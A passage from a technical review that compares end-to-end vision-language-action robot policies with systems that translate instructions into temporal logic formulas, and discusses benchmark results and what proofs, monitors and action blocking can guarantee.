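Singh and Kanjilal, of the company ragento.ai, had better results with far more data. Their program moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations, carried tasks into other scenes that contained the right objects, and kept 132,610 trajectories that succeeded in simulation. Because several tasks can then occur in each scene, the policy can't infer the request from the image alone. A language model wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction. Their policy, RageVLA, also receives a list of detected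 objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to work out the layout from image features alone.

RageVLA, which has 0.21 billion parameters, scored 72% overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for π0.5, which has 3.3 billion. The changed-task scores below use the new instruction for both models, and those for π0.5 come from the issue thread.

| Suite | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 10% | 96% |
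| Long | 18% | 42% |
| Spatial | 53% | 51% |
| Goal | 22% | 20% |

The improvement is very large when the request names a different grocery item, but there is no improvement in two of the four suites. Singh and Kanjilal did not test the new data and the object list separately, so it is unclear which helped. They report a single training run, entirely in simulation, and their detector recognises only LIBERO's objects.

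Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied trajectories and raised its overall score on their benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from better tolerance of camera changes. The score for reworded instructions rose from 81.0% to 85.8%, but the rewording never changes the task, so a policy that ignored the words could still pass.

The remedy of Zhan and colleagues has the same weakness. They train on many paraphrases, and when the robot runs they compare the policy's score for each action with the sentence, `s(a|o,l)`, and without it, `s(a|o,∅)`. The robot then acts on

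`s(a|o,∅) + γ (s(a|o,l) − s(a|o,∅))`, with `γ > 1`

which exaggerates whatever difference the sentence makes. Averaged over nine versions of the instruction, from the original to heavily masked ones, success rose from 52% to 82% for π0 and from 76% to 87% for π0.5.

However, success after "do something" also rose, from 26% to 65% for π0 and from 47% to 71% for π0.5. A policy that relied more on the request should not have got better at tasks nobody requested. Zhan and colleagues say their method makes the robot hesitate when an instruction is vague, but these figures are evidence against that. They also held two combinations of object and destination out of training, then briefly trained each model on them. After 10 steps of this extra training, π0.5 succeeded on 27% of attempts without the method and 31% with it. After 100 steps, it succeeded on 31% with or without it.

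### Separating the object from the skill

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) changed the network to make the instruction harder to ignore. Their model, w²VLA, receives a skill and an object as separate inputs. A vision-language model with fixed weights compares the object's name with each patch of the camera image and produces a heatmap of where the object seems to be. Training hides the ordinary image features half the time, which pushes the policy to rely on the heatmap and the skill.

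In one test on a real robot arm, the training data showed the arm rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards, and the researchers then asked it to rotate the banana. π0.5 and another VLA, OTTER, were almost perfect on the combinations of skill and object they had seen but failed to transfer the skill. w²VLA transferred skills reliably, including to objects absent from its training data.

Two short inputs are a poor interface for people, so Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using a language model to turn requests into commands. In their example, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a photograph, a list of seven skills and a request to clear the table and put the produce on the blue plate. It identifies the produce as the banana, the carrot and the pepper, and returns eight commands, such as picking up the banana and placing it on the plate. The action model receives only these commands, however the person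 phrases the request, and a program can reject an unknown skill before the robot moves. Tsagkas and colleagues did not use this planner in their main experiments, so they have no success rate for the planner and action model together.

A planner can handle odd phrasing, but it cannot make the action model follow commands. The requests in *LangGap* were already short and clear, and π0.5 still never took an object to a new destination. The kitchen rule in the book errand, "keep out until the floor is dry", would also be hard to pass to the action model, because a list of skills and objects cannot express it. The planner could delay any command that involves the kitchen, but the action model might still take a short cut through it during another command.

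Another option is to have the language model write the whole robot program. Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, a system that writes and debugs a program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE reportedly came close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and changed-task tests. On one set of tasks, the two most successful models took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task. ASPIRE used different layouts and additional depth data, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the VLAs.

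### From changed behaviour to a goal

Changing an input and watching the result is a sound way to find out what a policy depends on. Singh and Kanjilal tested RageVLA this way by giving each object in its object list another object's position and leaving the images unchanged. The success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was clearly using the listed positions. A VLA that took a formula instead of a sentence would need the same test.

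These experiments do not show which goal the policy has, if it has one. Suppose a robot always takes the book to the sofa, whatever anyone says. It might be trying to get the book onto the sofa, to put whatever it is holding on the nearest soft surface, or only to repeat a practised path. If the robot followed the sofa to a new position, that would rule out the fixed path, but other explanations would remain, and they could lead to different behaviour in another house. Even if a robot responds to every change of wording, it may have learned a rule that matches the request only in the tested scenes. An explanation the model writes before acting cannot show which goal it has unless changing the explanation also changes the action.

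The results are also weak evidence about general language-model agents. Apart from the work on w²VLA, they come from simulated tabletop tasks and models fine-tuned on a few dozen such tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 could not have translated nearly all the mine rover commands correctly without using the words, and ASPIRE's results suggest that a frontier language model can handle the changed tasks that most VLAs fail. The problem seems to be how developers train the part that moves the arm. Any agent whose training pairs each kind of situation with one kind of request could have the same problem. For example, a coding agent that had always seen failing tests with a request to fix them might start fixing them when someone asked only for an explanation, but none of these experiments tested such an agent.

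## Which route completes more tasks when both are tested?

In published comparisons, translating the instruction into a temporal logic formula helps most when the task has ordering rules, places to avoid or a tight deadline. On simple errands, it often makes no difference or lowers the success rate. Systems that use formulas usually also have a planner that end-to-end policies lack, so some of their advantage may come from the planner.

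### An early comparison with blocks

Before language models could write explicit goals, researchers were already building agents that turned an instruction into an explicit goal and then acted on it. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) presents DECSTR, an agent that moves three blocks with a simulated gripper. Each goal is a set of nine true-or-false values describing which blocks are close together and which are above which. Only 35 combinations are physically possible. DECSTR first learns to reach these arrangements without language, choosing its own goals. A second network then learns from 5,000 examples to turn a sentence such as "get red above green" into arrangements that satisfy it.

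A sentence usually allows many arrangements, 16.7 on average for a given starting position in the test data. If DECSTR fails to reach one, it can generate another and try that. An end-to-end policy that takes the sentence as input has no such alternatives, and its behaviour varies only by chance. Akakzia and colleagues report DECSTR's variety and its ability to switch strategy after a failure as advantages over an end-to-end learner.

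DECSTR's goals are much less expressive than LTL formulas because they describe only a final arrangement, and the designers chose the nine statements in advance. But formulas have the same advantage. `F book_on_sofa` doesn't specify a route, so a planner can look for another one if the hall is blocked.

### Language models as planners

By 2023 a general language model could write the formula after seeing a few examples. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *AutoTAMP*, compared three ways of using GPT-3 and GPT-4 to move simulated robots around flat maps:

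- The model writes the whole path as a list of positions and times.
- The model writes a list of places to visit, and a planner finds a path for each leg. In one version, the model can revise the list if a leg turns out to be impossible.
- The model writes a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), and the same planner finds a path for the whole task.

AutoTAMP adds two checks to the version with the formula. First, a program reports syntax errors to the model, which corrects them. The model then receives the sequence of places on the planned path, checks whether it matches the instruction, and rewrites the formula if it does not.

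GPT-4 never succeeded in more than 9.5% of cases when it wrote whole paths. The table compares AutoTAMP with the best method in which GPT-4 listed the places to visit.

| Map | Difficulty | GPT-4 lists the places | AutoTAMP with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HouseWorld1 | Visiting rooms, with no strict time limit | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| HouseWorld2 | The same, with a strict time limit | 49.0% | 82.0% |
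| Chip's Challenge | Doors that need particular keys | 0% | 87.7% |
| Overcooked | Several robots, little space, a time limit | 17.0% | 100% |
| Rover | Several robots that must observe before they transmit, with limits on time and energy | 0% | 79.0% |
| Wall | Several robots, a bottleneck, a time limit | 47.0% | 100% |

The two HouseWorld tests use the same house and instructions, but only HouseWorld2 has a strict deadline. Without one, any workable path would do, and GPT-4 usually listed the right rooms. AutoTAMP did worse than this direct planner in that test because it sometimes mistranslated the instruction. The deadline in HouseWorld2 allowed 25% more time than the correct path takes at full speed. It nearly halved the direct planner's success rate but hardly affected AutoTAMP's, because the STL planner could choose the order of visits and the path together.

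AutoTAMP's checks also account for some of its lead. Without them, the formula route succeeded in only 42.0% of the HouseWorld2 cases, fewer than the best direct planner. The direct planners had no comparable check of the finished plan, though one might have helped them too. On the other four difficult maps, however, the formula route was still far ahead without the checks, succeeding in 42.7% to 95% of cases.

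*LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues, 2025) reports another large gap on GameTraversalBenchmark, a set of 150 game maps on which an agent must reach several objectives in order. When GPT-4o planned the path itself, the agent reached the exact positions in 7.84% of tests. When GPT-4o wrote a formula and a search algorithm found the path, the agent reached them in 78.91%.

LTLCodeGen has the language model write a short Python program that calls functions such as `ltl_and` and `ltl_eventually`. Running the program produces the formula, so if the program runs, the formula has no missing brackets or operands. The system then compiles the formula to an automaton and plans with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm.

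This comparison mainly shows that A* is better than GPT-4o at planning routes on a map. The instructions had the form "complete this, then this, then this", so a program could have split each one at the word "then" and run A* on every leg without any temporal logic. Rabiei and colleagues did not test this simpler system, so it is unknown how much the formula itself contributed.

The formula also caused some of the failures. It did not allow the agent to reach a later objective early, so the planner found no path when the only way to the first objective ran through a later one. Somebody who asks a friend to go to the bakery and then the bank would not mind if the friend walked past the bank on the way to the bakery.

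### Ordering rules and implicit requests

Quartey matched the systems more closely when he tested LIMP, his system for translating instructions into LTL. The baselines were NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model chooses a sequence of subgoals, and Code-as-Policies, in which it writes a program. All three used GPT-4, with the same examples in their prompts. He also gave the baselines LIMP's object-finding module, path planner and robot skills.

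LIMP's formulas can contain descriptions, such as a yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove. Vision models find every cabinet, fridge and stove in images the robot has already taken, and a program discards those whose positions don't fit the description. The program can test eight relations, including "above", "behind" and "between". When planning a route for one transition of the automaton, LIMP's path planner treats places where the robot would break a rule as obstacles.

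The test used 150 instructions in five real environments. The table shows how often each system produced a plan that met every requirement in the instruction.

| Type of instruction | Number | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies | LIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as "Move the soda can to the box" | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 75% | 46% | 79% |
| Complex or implicit wording | 25 | 96% | 68% | 76% |
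| Complex ordering and avoidance | 37 | 35% | 38% | 65% |
| Ordering and avoidance with spatial descriptions | 39 | 38% | 38% | 79% |

LIMP produced a correct plan for about 118 of the 150 instructions, NLMap-SayCan for 95 and Code-as-Policies for 82. LIMP's lead over NLMap-SayCan comes from the 76 instructions in the last two rows, where LIMP produced about 55 correct plans and NLMap-SayCan about 28. On the other 74, NLMap-SayCan was slightly ahead, with 67 to LIMP's 63.

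One of the difficult instructions sends the robot to an elevator, a front desk and a kitchen table, and forbids it to return to the elevator once it has seen the front desk. Like the kitchen rule in the book errand, `NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry`, this rule applies during only part of the task. A list of subgoals can't easily express such a rule. LIMP also put the subgoals in the right order much more often, in 76% and 92% of cases in the last two rows, compared with at most 41% for either baseline. Its lead therefore doesn't come only from planning better routes around forbidden places.

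NLMap-SayCan did better than LIMP on requests that leave something out. In one, the speaker says they like fruit and asks for something they would like on the sofa, without naming a fruit. NLMap-SayCan could suggest fruits, but Quartey had not designed LIMP's translation step to do so. LTLCodeGen had similar trouble on a real robot. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on all the tasks that named their objects but on only seven of the ten that did not, such as a request to watch a romantic comedy. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it failed all ten, although every formula was grammatical.

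A translator that can identify an apple on the table as a fruit could put the apple in the formula, so temporal logic doesn't prevent these systems from choosing a fruit. This weakness should shrink as language models improve, provided that the translator receives information about what is in the room.

Quartey's figures are for plans and do not include failures of the arm or gripper. They were also measured without LIMP's option for users to correct the translation. When the system chose the prompt's translation examples at random instead of by similarity to the instruction, success on the complex ordering and avoidance set fell from 65% to 57%, which was still well above both baselines.

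### A formula as input to a neural network

All these results are harder to interpret because a planner contributed to them. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes the planner by giving the formula directly to its model, TL-VLA, in place of the sentence an ordinary VLA would receive. A network processes the formula as a tree, with operators at the branches and statements such as `on(cup, tray)` at the ends, and combines it with features from the camera images to produce the next few movements.

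The main test was CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm tries to complete five tasks in a row. The policies trained in three environments and attempted 1,000 such chains in a fourth. If the policy completes `c_i` tasks in chain `i` before its first failure, the average chain length is

`(1/N) Σ_i c_i`

with a maximum of 5. All the policies in the next table started from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model.

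| Preparation before training on CALVIN | Input | Average chain length | All five tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sentence | 3.485 | 48.6% |
| None | Formula | 2.685 | 30.8% |
| Practice at predicting robot actions | Sentence | 3.610 | 53.5% |
| Practice at predicting robot actions | Formula | 3.578 | 54.5% |
| The same practice, plus lessons in reading formulas | Formula | 3.800 | 62.3% |
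| The same practice, plus lessons in reading formulas | Sentence | No result | No result |

Without prior training, the robot completed 0.8 fewer tasks per chain with a formula than with an instruction in ordinary language. Qwen3-VL had already learned from a great deal of ordinary language, whereas the part that reads formulas started untrained. Training on robot data first almost closed the gap. The remaining difference of 0.032 is too small to matter, since the choice of test chains alone gives a comparable difference in this table a 95% margin of about ±0.16.

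The best result came from pretraining that also taught the network to read formulas. The training loss was

`L = L_act + λ L_align`

where `L_act` measures errors in predicting the robot's actions. `L_align` measures how far one representation of the formula is from a language model's representation of the matching sentence. The weight `λ` rises to 0.1 during the first 1,000 updates. A second representation preserves the order and structure of the formula and does not have to resemble the sentence.

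This result does not show that formulas are better inputs than sentences. The last row of the table is empty because Liu and colleagues report no policy that had the full pretraining and then received sentences. Learning to match formulas with sentences might have improved that policy too. The formula and sentence policies also differ in how they read the network's features, which is why the formula policies take about 100 milliseconds to choose their next movements and the sentence policies take 289.

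CALVIN is also a poor test of temporal logic. Its evaluator gives the policy one task at a time, so the policy never receives a formula that covers all five. The improvement from the lessons in reading formulas comes from small gains on each task after the first. With formulas as input, the policies with and without those lessons completed the first task about equally often (89.9% and 90.7%). After that, the policy with the lessons completed about 91% of the tasks it reached, and the other about 88%. Over four more tasks, that gap of three percentage points per task compounds to about eight points in completed chains.

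Liu and colleagues also tested TL-VLA on LIBERO-10, ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, where it succeeded 95.8% of the time. Comparable policies that received their instructions as sentences scored between 88.4% and 93.8%. But a high LIBERO score is weak evidence that a policy uses its instruction, whether the instruction is a sentence or a formula.

### Tasks whose order matters

Two other tests of TL-VLA gave the policy a formula for the whole task. LIBERO-Mem contains tasks with several stages, and the policy sees only the current camera images, so it has to infer its progress. TL-VLA succeeded in 65% of 200 trials, compared with 45% for a policy given sentences.

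More than half of the difference comes from two of the ten tasks. In one, the robot has to swap two bowls by first moving one to an empty plate. In the other, it has to move three bowls round in a fixed order, again using an empty plate. TL-VLA succeeded in 60% of trials on the first task and 55% on the second, compared with 5% and 0% for the policy with sentences. On the other eight tasks it led by an average of 11 percentage points, though on one of them it did worse, succeeding in 40% of trials compared with 55%.

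The formula states the intermediate moves, which the English sentence may leave the robot to work out. Liu and colleagues count this as a benefit of the formula, which is reasonable because whoever writes one has to spell out the steps. But a longer English instruction could list the same moves, and they did not test one. The policy given sentences also lacked TL-VLA's special pretraining, so the 20-point gap combines the effects of the pretraining, the extra detail and the logical notation.

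The other test separates the effect of the input from the effect of pretraining. A simulated Panda robot arm had to satisfy 128 formulas that were not in the training data. Some had one goal, some had several goals or a required order, and all had obstacles to avoid. Each policy generated up to 256 candidate movements, and a task counted as solved if any of them satisfied the formula.

| Input and preparation | First candidate works | One of 256 works |
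|---|---|---|
| Sentence, no special pretraining | 4.2% | 37.0% |
| Formula, no special pretraining | 14.8% | 48.4% |
| Formula, with lessons in reading formulas | 18.8% | 59.6% |

Here the formula helped even without special pretraining, the reverse of the result on CALVIN. The formula accounts for about half of the total improvement at 256 candidates, and the pretraining accounts for the rest. All three policies solved every single-goal task. On tasks with a required order, the success rates were 59% with sentences, 77% with formulas, and 87% with formulas and the pretraining. This is the study's best evidence that a neural network can benefit from being given the structure of a complicated task.

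A robot could match the scores for 256 candidates only if it had a way to pick out a successful one. With an accurate simulator, it could simulate them all and check each against the formula. Without one, it would have to rely on its first attempt, which failed more than 80% of the time.

In all these tests, a program built the formulas from the benchmarks' own task definitions, so TL-VLA was never tested on a mistranslated instruction. If a translator supplied the formulas instead, and the robot failed whenever the translation was wrong, the translator would have to be right at least 69% of the time for TL-VLA to keep its lead on LIBERO-Mem, since 0.69 × 65% is about 45%. On CALVIN, the translator would have to be right about 97% of the time on each task for TL-VLA to complete as many full chains as the best policy given sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 was about that accurate on the mine rover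 commands, but much less accurate on nested formulas. All the tests were also run in simulation, and Liu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so another training run might change the smaller differences.

### A sentence and a formula together

A robot can also receive both a sentence and a formula, as in *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where the sentence gives the main task and a formula in STL adds any further requirement. A simulated drone flies through regions of a warehouse in the order the sentence gives, and the formula might require it to stay above a certain height for part of the flight. Wang, Zhao and colleagues first trained the VLA π0.5 on flights that satisfied their formulas, then on pairs of similar flights in which only one satisfied the formula.

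On formulas from the training data, the drone satisfied the requirement in 82.0% of flights, up from 41.3% before this training. It completed the main task in 89.0% of flights, down slightly from 90.5%. Satisfaction also rose from 50.0% to 74.8% on formulas with new numbers, and from 56.8% to 82.0% on formulas with new structures.

The original policy never received the requirement, so telling the drone about it was likely to help. A better comparison is with a policy that had the same training but received the formula as text after the sentence. That policy satisfied 66.5% of the familiar formulas and 70.1% of those with new numbers, so reading the formula as a tree gave a large advantage on familiar formulas and a small one on those with new numbers. Because the text was still a formula, the experiment doesn't show whether a clear English sentence would have worked as well.

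About one flight in five still broke the requirement, so Logic-VLA is less reliable than an exact planner. Training a network more strongly to satisfy a formula can also make it complete its main task less often. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy to satisfy the formulas by as wide a margin as possible, it satisfied 78.8% of the familiar ones but completed the main task in only 45.0% of flights.

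### Using the formula while the robot moves

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula outside the network and uses it throughout the task. GPT-5.4 writes an STL formula from the instruction and a camera image, using predicates from a fixed list. A program splits the formula into stages and repeats the lasting rules in each one, so the rule about the vase still applies after the robot has picked up the book.

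STL also measures how well a movement satisfies a rule. If the gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from the vase, a closest approach of 12 centimetres gives a margin of 2 centimetres, and a closest approach of 7 gives −3. The margin is the lowest value over time for a rule that must always hold, and the highest for something that must happen eventually. STeP's controller looks 1.6 seconds ahead and chooses movements that follow its planned path while increasing the margin. If the robot breaks a rule, GPT-5.4 receives a report of which rule it broke, when and by how much, and can make a new plan.

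To test this, Torshizi and colleagues added rules about distance, order and timing to LIBERO tasks, which gave 49 combinations of task and rules. They compared STeP with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with a version of their own system in which GPT-5.4 wrote a cost function instead of a formula for the controller.

| System | Completed the task | Broke a rule | Completed it and obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
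| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 writes a cost function | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The version with a cost function is the more useful comparison because it uses the same language model. It never completed a task while obeying a timing rule, whereas STeP did so 73% of the time. A rule like "wait five seconds first" is hard to express in a cost function that scores the robot's current position, but can be written directly in STL. The gap was smaller for rules about order and preconditions, at 67% to 100%. The cost-function version completed only 27% of the tasks even when broken rules didn't count, so it was also poor at basic manipulation, and a better-designed cost function might close part of the gap.

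Comparisons between STeP and the VLAs are less fair. In the LIBERO tests, STeP read the objects' exact positions from the simulator, while a VLA must find them in camera images. Even so, STeP scored only 82% on the standard tasks, compared with 97% for π0.5. On LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects or changes the task, STeP succeeded in 54% to 89% of attempts in five of six settings, and no rival scored above 38% in any setting. The rivals' scores come from an earlier paper, and those for changed tasks may be affected by the file-name fault Singh and Kanjilal describe, which gives the robot the old instruction.

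The feedback seems to help the robot recover from mistakes. In one experiment, a ketchup bottle prevented a drawer from closing. With a record of recent images, subtasks and margins, GPT-5.4 could detect that the drawer had stopped at the same point and infer that the bottle was in the way. The robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with this record and in 4 of 20 without it. Removing the record took away the images as well as the margins, so the experiment does not show how much the formula contributed.

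### Would a stronger language model close the gap?

The largest leads over direct planning come from tests with GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the language models of 2026. *AutoTAMP* gives some idea of how the lead changes as models improve, because Chen and colleagues ran every method with both GPT-3 and GPT-4. The table shows AutoTAMP's lead over the best direct method, in percentage points.

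| Map | Lead with GPT-3 | Lead with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HouseWorld1 | −17.0 | −9.5 |
| HouseWorld2 | 22.0 | 33.0 |
| Chip's Challenge | 74.3 | 87.7 |
| Overcooked | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| Rover | 60.7 | 79.0 |
| Wall | 82.7 | 53.0 |

AutoTAMP's lead over direct planning grew on four of the five maps with strict constraints when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3. GPT-4 made fewer translation errors, which raised AutoTAMP's success rate by more than direct planning improved. The lead shrank on the Wall map, where direct planning rose from 7% to 47% and AutoTAMP from 89.7% to 100%. If later models kept improving at direct planning, the other gaps would eventually have to shrink too, because AutoTAMP can't score above 100%. Results from two old models aren't enough to show when that would happen.

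Tests with newer models do not show which route completes more tasks. *STeP* found that GPT-5.4 did much better with a formula than with a cost function, but it did not test the model planning the task by itself. Without a formula, results vary widely among systems in which a language model writes the robot's program. One such system, CaP-Agent0, scored between 12% and 26% on LIBERO-PRO, according to the figures that Torshizi and colleagues cite. ASPIRE, which also debugs its programs, reportedly came close to full success on the same benchmark, though under different conditions. If so, a strong language model doesn't need temporal logic for such tasks. But most of these tasks involve moving one object to one place, where the formula had little or no advantage even with GPT-4.

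The claim that better models make formulas unnecessary also conflates the formula with the planner. A language model can call a path planner without a formula, so it does not have to work out every step around a wall itself. It could run the planner once for each leg of the route and pass it a list of places to avoid. A strong model might also keep track of a rule such as "never go back to the elevator after the front desk" without writing it in logic. The formula would then add less to the success rate, but a program could still use it to check the whole route against the rule.

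A fair test would have one 2026 model follow instructions with several ordering and avoidance rules, writing a formula in half of the trials and calling the planner directly in the other half. The model would have the same map, path planner and chance to review its plan in both halves. None of the experiments above does this, so the 71-point gap in *LTLCodeGen* is a poor guide to how much a formula would help a current model. LIMP's lead of 27 to 41 points over the baselines on ordering and avoidance is a better guide because all three systems had the same planner, but it was also measured with GPT-4.

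## What does a guarantee about a formula cover?

When a model checker or an exact planner certifies a plan, it proves that every run of a model satisfies a formula. Let `M` be the model of the robot following its plan in the house, `L` the labelling function and `φ` the formula. The proof then establishes that

`for every run s_0, s_1, s_2, ... of M, the trace L(s_0), L(s_1), L(s_2), ... satisfies φ`

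Quartey distinguishes two ways to guarantee that a property holds. Model checking checks whether a finished model satisfies the property, while synthesis constructs behaviour that satisfies it. A model checker typically compiles the negation of the property, `NOT φ`, into an automaton and searches for a run of the model that this automaton accepts. Any such run is a counterexample that an engineer can examine. An exhaustive search that finds none proves the property.

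When the model allows more than one run, a plan must satisfy the formula in all of them. If the floor may dry at any moment or never, the hall route still satisfies the formula for the book errand, `F(holding_book AND F book_on_sofa) AND (NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry)`, in every run, so the engineer doesn't need to estimate the drying time. But if the gripper may also drop the book on any attempt, there is a run in which it drops the book every time, so no plan can be proved to satisfy the formula. The engineer must either assume that some attempt eventually works or settle for a probability of success. Either way, the guarantee covers only the events included in the model.

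### Failing with the proof intact

According to Quartey, a plan of this kind is correct relative to its specification, grounding and action model. The robot's motors and controllers then have to carry it out. The errand can go wrong at any of these points even if the proof contains no mistakes.

| Assumption | What goes wrong in the house | Why the proof stands |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: the formula states the request | The translator drops the kitchen rule, and the robot carries the book across the wet floor | The run satisfies the shorter formula |
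| Grounding: the propositions match the world | A classifier mistakes the shine of a wet floor for polish and reports `floor_dry` | According to the labels, the rule had lapsed |
| World model: the model includes whatever can happen | A child takes the book from the robot in the hall | In the model, only the robot moves the book |
| Low-level control: the robot moves as planned | The wheels slip at the kitchen door, and the robot slides onto the wet tiles | The planned route stays in the hall |

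Control failures and modelling failures can overlap. For example, a slipping wheel is a control failure if the model describes only rooms, but a modelling failure if the model also describes wheels.

### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented. Suppose the translation is right 95% of the time, the grounding 90% and the execution 90%, where execution covers both the world model and the control. If the errors are independent,

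`0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695`

so about 77% of runs do what the person meant, even though the planner has a valid proof for all of them. The true figure could be a little higher, because some errors do no harm. A missing kitchen rule makes no difference on a day when the hall is the shortest way anyway.

A monitor that uses the same formula and detectors would miss more than half of the failures. It can detect the 10% of runs in which execution goes wrong. In another 13%, execution is fine but the formula or the labels are wrong, so the monitor reports success.

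Correlation between errors in the three steps has a limited effect on the success rate. If no two errors fall in the same run, 75% of runs succeed. If the errors coincide as much as possible, 90% do. Correlation between a step's errors and those of its check matters more. Suppose a second translator is also wrong on 5% of instructions. If the two translators' errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of instructions, and comparing their formulas exposes nearly every mistake, but the comparison exposes none if both misread the same sentences in the same way.

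Detecting an error helps most when the robot can try again. If the robot notices every dropped book and makes a second attempt with the same chance of success, execution rises to 99% and the total to about 85%. If a person reads the formulas and corrects four in five of the mistranslations, the total rises only to about 80%, because translation was already the most reliable step. Some errors can't be undone, such as entering the wet kitchen, because the robot has already broken the rule by the time it notices.

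### Proof, monitoring and blocking

A proof requires a model and is completed before the robot moves, while a monitor runs the automaton alongside the agent and requires only the trace. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four verdicts for a run that has not finished. These verdicts apply to the automaton for the book errand as follows.

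| Verdict so far | Meaning | States of the book automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | No continuation can break the formula | `2-off` |
| Currently satisfied | The run would pass if it stopped now, but may still fail | `2-on` |
| Currently violated | The run would fail if it stopped now, but may still pass | `0-on`, `1-on`, `0-off`, `1-off` |
| Permanently violated | No continuation can repair it | `fail` |

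For a rule such as `G NOT in_kitchen` ("always stay out of the kitchen"), the monitor never returns "satisfied" while the run continues. As Quartey notes, a run that has been safe so far doesn't prove that it will always be safe.

Beyond monitoring, a program can check each action before it happens and block any that would lead to `fail`. This can enforce the kitchen rule but cannot ensure that the book is delivered, because a robot that is blocked whenever it tries to enter the kitchen may wait in the hall. Checking only one step ahead may also not be enough. Suppose the patio door locks behind the robot and the only other way in is through the kitchen. Going outside breaks no rule, but the delivery then depends on the floor drying. The program needs a model of the house to predict this, so it relies on some of the same assumptions as a proof.

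Like monitoring, blocking does not require the agent to have a formal goal. It works on an end-to-end policy if ordinary software can predict the effect of the next movement and, for example, stop the wheels at the kitchen door. If that software is simple enough, an engineer can prove that the robot stays out of the kitchen whatever the network does, by reasoning only about the software and the brakes. A proof about the policy itself would have to cover every image the camera might produce, which is far harder for a large network.

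Language-model agents that use software tools are easier to block because they name each action before it runs. If such an agent writes out a whole plan first, a model checker can examine that too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of specification, verification and enforcement, points out that standard temporal logics give yes-or-no verdicts, whereas the safety of an agent with random behaviour is probabilistic. Blocking avoids that difficulty for the rules it enforces, because a refused action does not run, however likely the model was to propose it.

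### Voting on the formula and masking the plan

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) combines a check on the translation with blocking during planning. A language model explains and paraphrases the command 20 times, and a fine-tuned translator writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. A program groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and picks one from the largest group. This voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on commands for a drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm.

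Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting can give high confidence in the output of a translator that is right more than half of the time. This is true if the translator's errors are independent. With 200 independent votes, each 88% likely to be right, the majority would almost never be wrong. The remaining errors on 2% and 5% of commands therefore probably come from sentences that the model tends to mistranslate in the same way. For those sentences, a large majority is not evidence that the formula is right.

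A second language model writes the plan one step at a time while an automaton tracks it. In one example, the model gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.04 to visiting landmarks A, B and D next. Visiting A would make the formula impossible to satisfy, so the program sets A's probability to zero and rescales those of B and D to 0.76 and 0.16. GraFT uses the same kind of mask to rule out ungrammatical formulas.

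The tests used 500 simulated tasks for the drone and 500 for the arm, with one to five constraints per task. A plan counted as safe only if it satisfied the whole task specification. Safety Chip, an earlier system, checks each step with an automaton and asks GPT-4 for another step after a violation.

| Planner | Safe drone plans | Safe arm plans | Drone planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 30.8% | 2.2 s |
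| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s |
| Exhaustive search over the formula | 84.6% | 74.0% | 140.7 s |
| SELP without masking | 80.8% | 69.6% | 2.9 s |
| SELP without fine-tuning the planner | 77.8% | 81.4% | 10.1 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s |

The exhaustive search guarantees that any plan it returns satisfies its formula, but not that it will return one. It did worse than SELP because it often exceeded the limit of 300 seconds.

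SELP's plans reached every location in all the drone tasks, but 4.8% of them broke the specification. Masking should have prevented this if the formula was right, so the errors probably came from the translation. GPT-4 scored low, but it had only three examples and no special training, so the comparison overstates SELP's advantage over a current language model.

### Checking a finished plan

At the University of California, Merced, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, built a checker for farm robots. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 turns the instruction into a mission, a file of actions and conditions. A separate copy, which does not see the mission, turns the same instruction into an LTL formula. Three steps follow:

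1. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, generates sample runs that satisfy the formula.
2. GPT-5 judges whether the sample runs match the instruction. If they do not, Claude rewrites the formula.
3. SPIN, a model checker, searches every run of the mission for a violation of the formula. If it finds one, Claude rewrites the mission.

The system attempted 14 missions five times each. An attempt succeeded if the three language models agreed, SPIN verified the mission, and the result matched what the user wanted.

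| Source of the missions | Successes | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with exact wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Researchers, with vague wording such as "low" for "less than 30°C" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

One conflict came from a request for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings in total or two at each tree. GPT-5 rejected the formula's interpretation, and Claude corrected it. Zuzuárregui and Carpin do not report how many missions would have been right without the checks, so it is unknown how much the checks helped.

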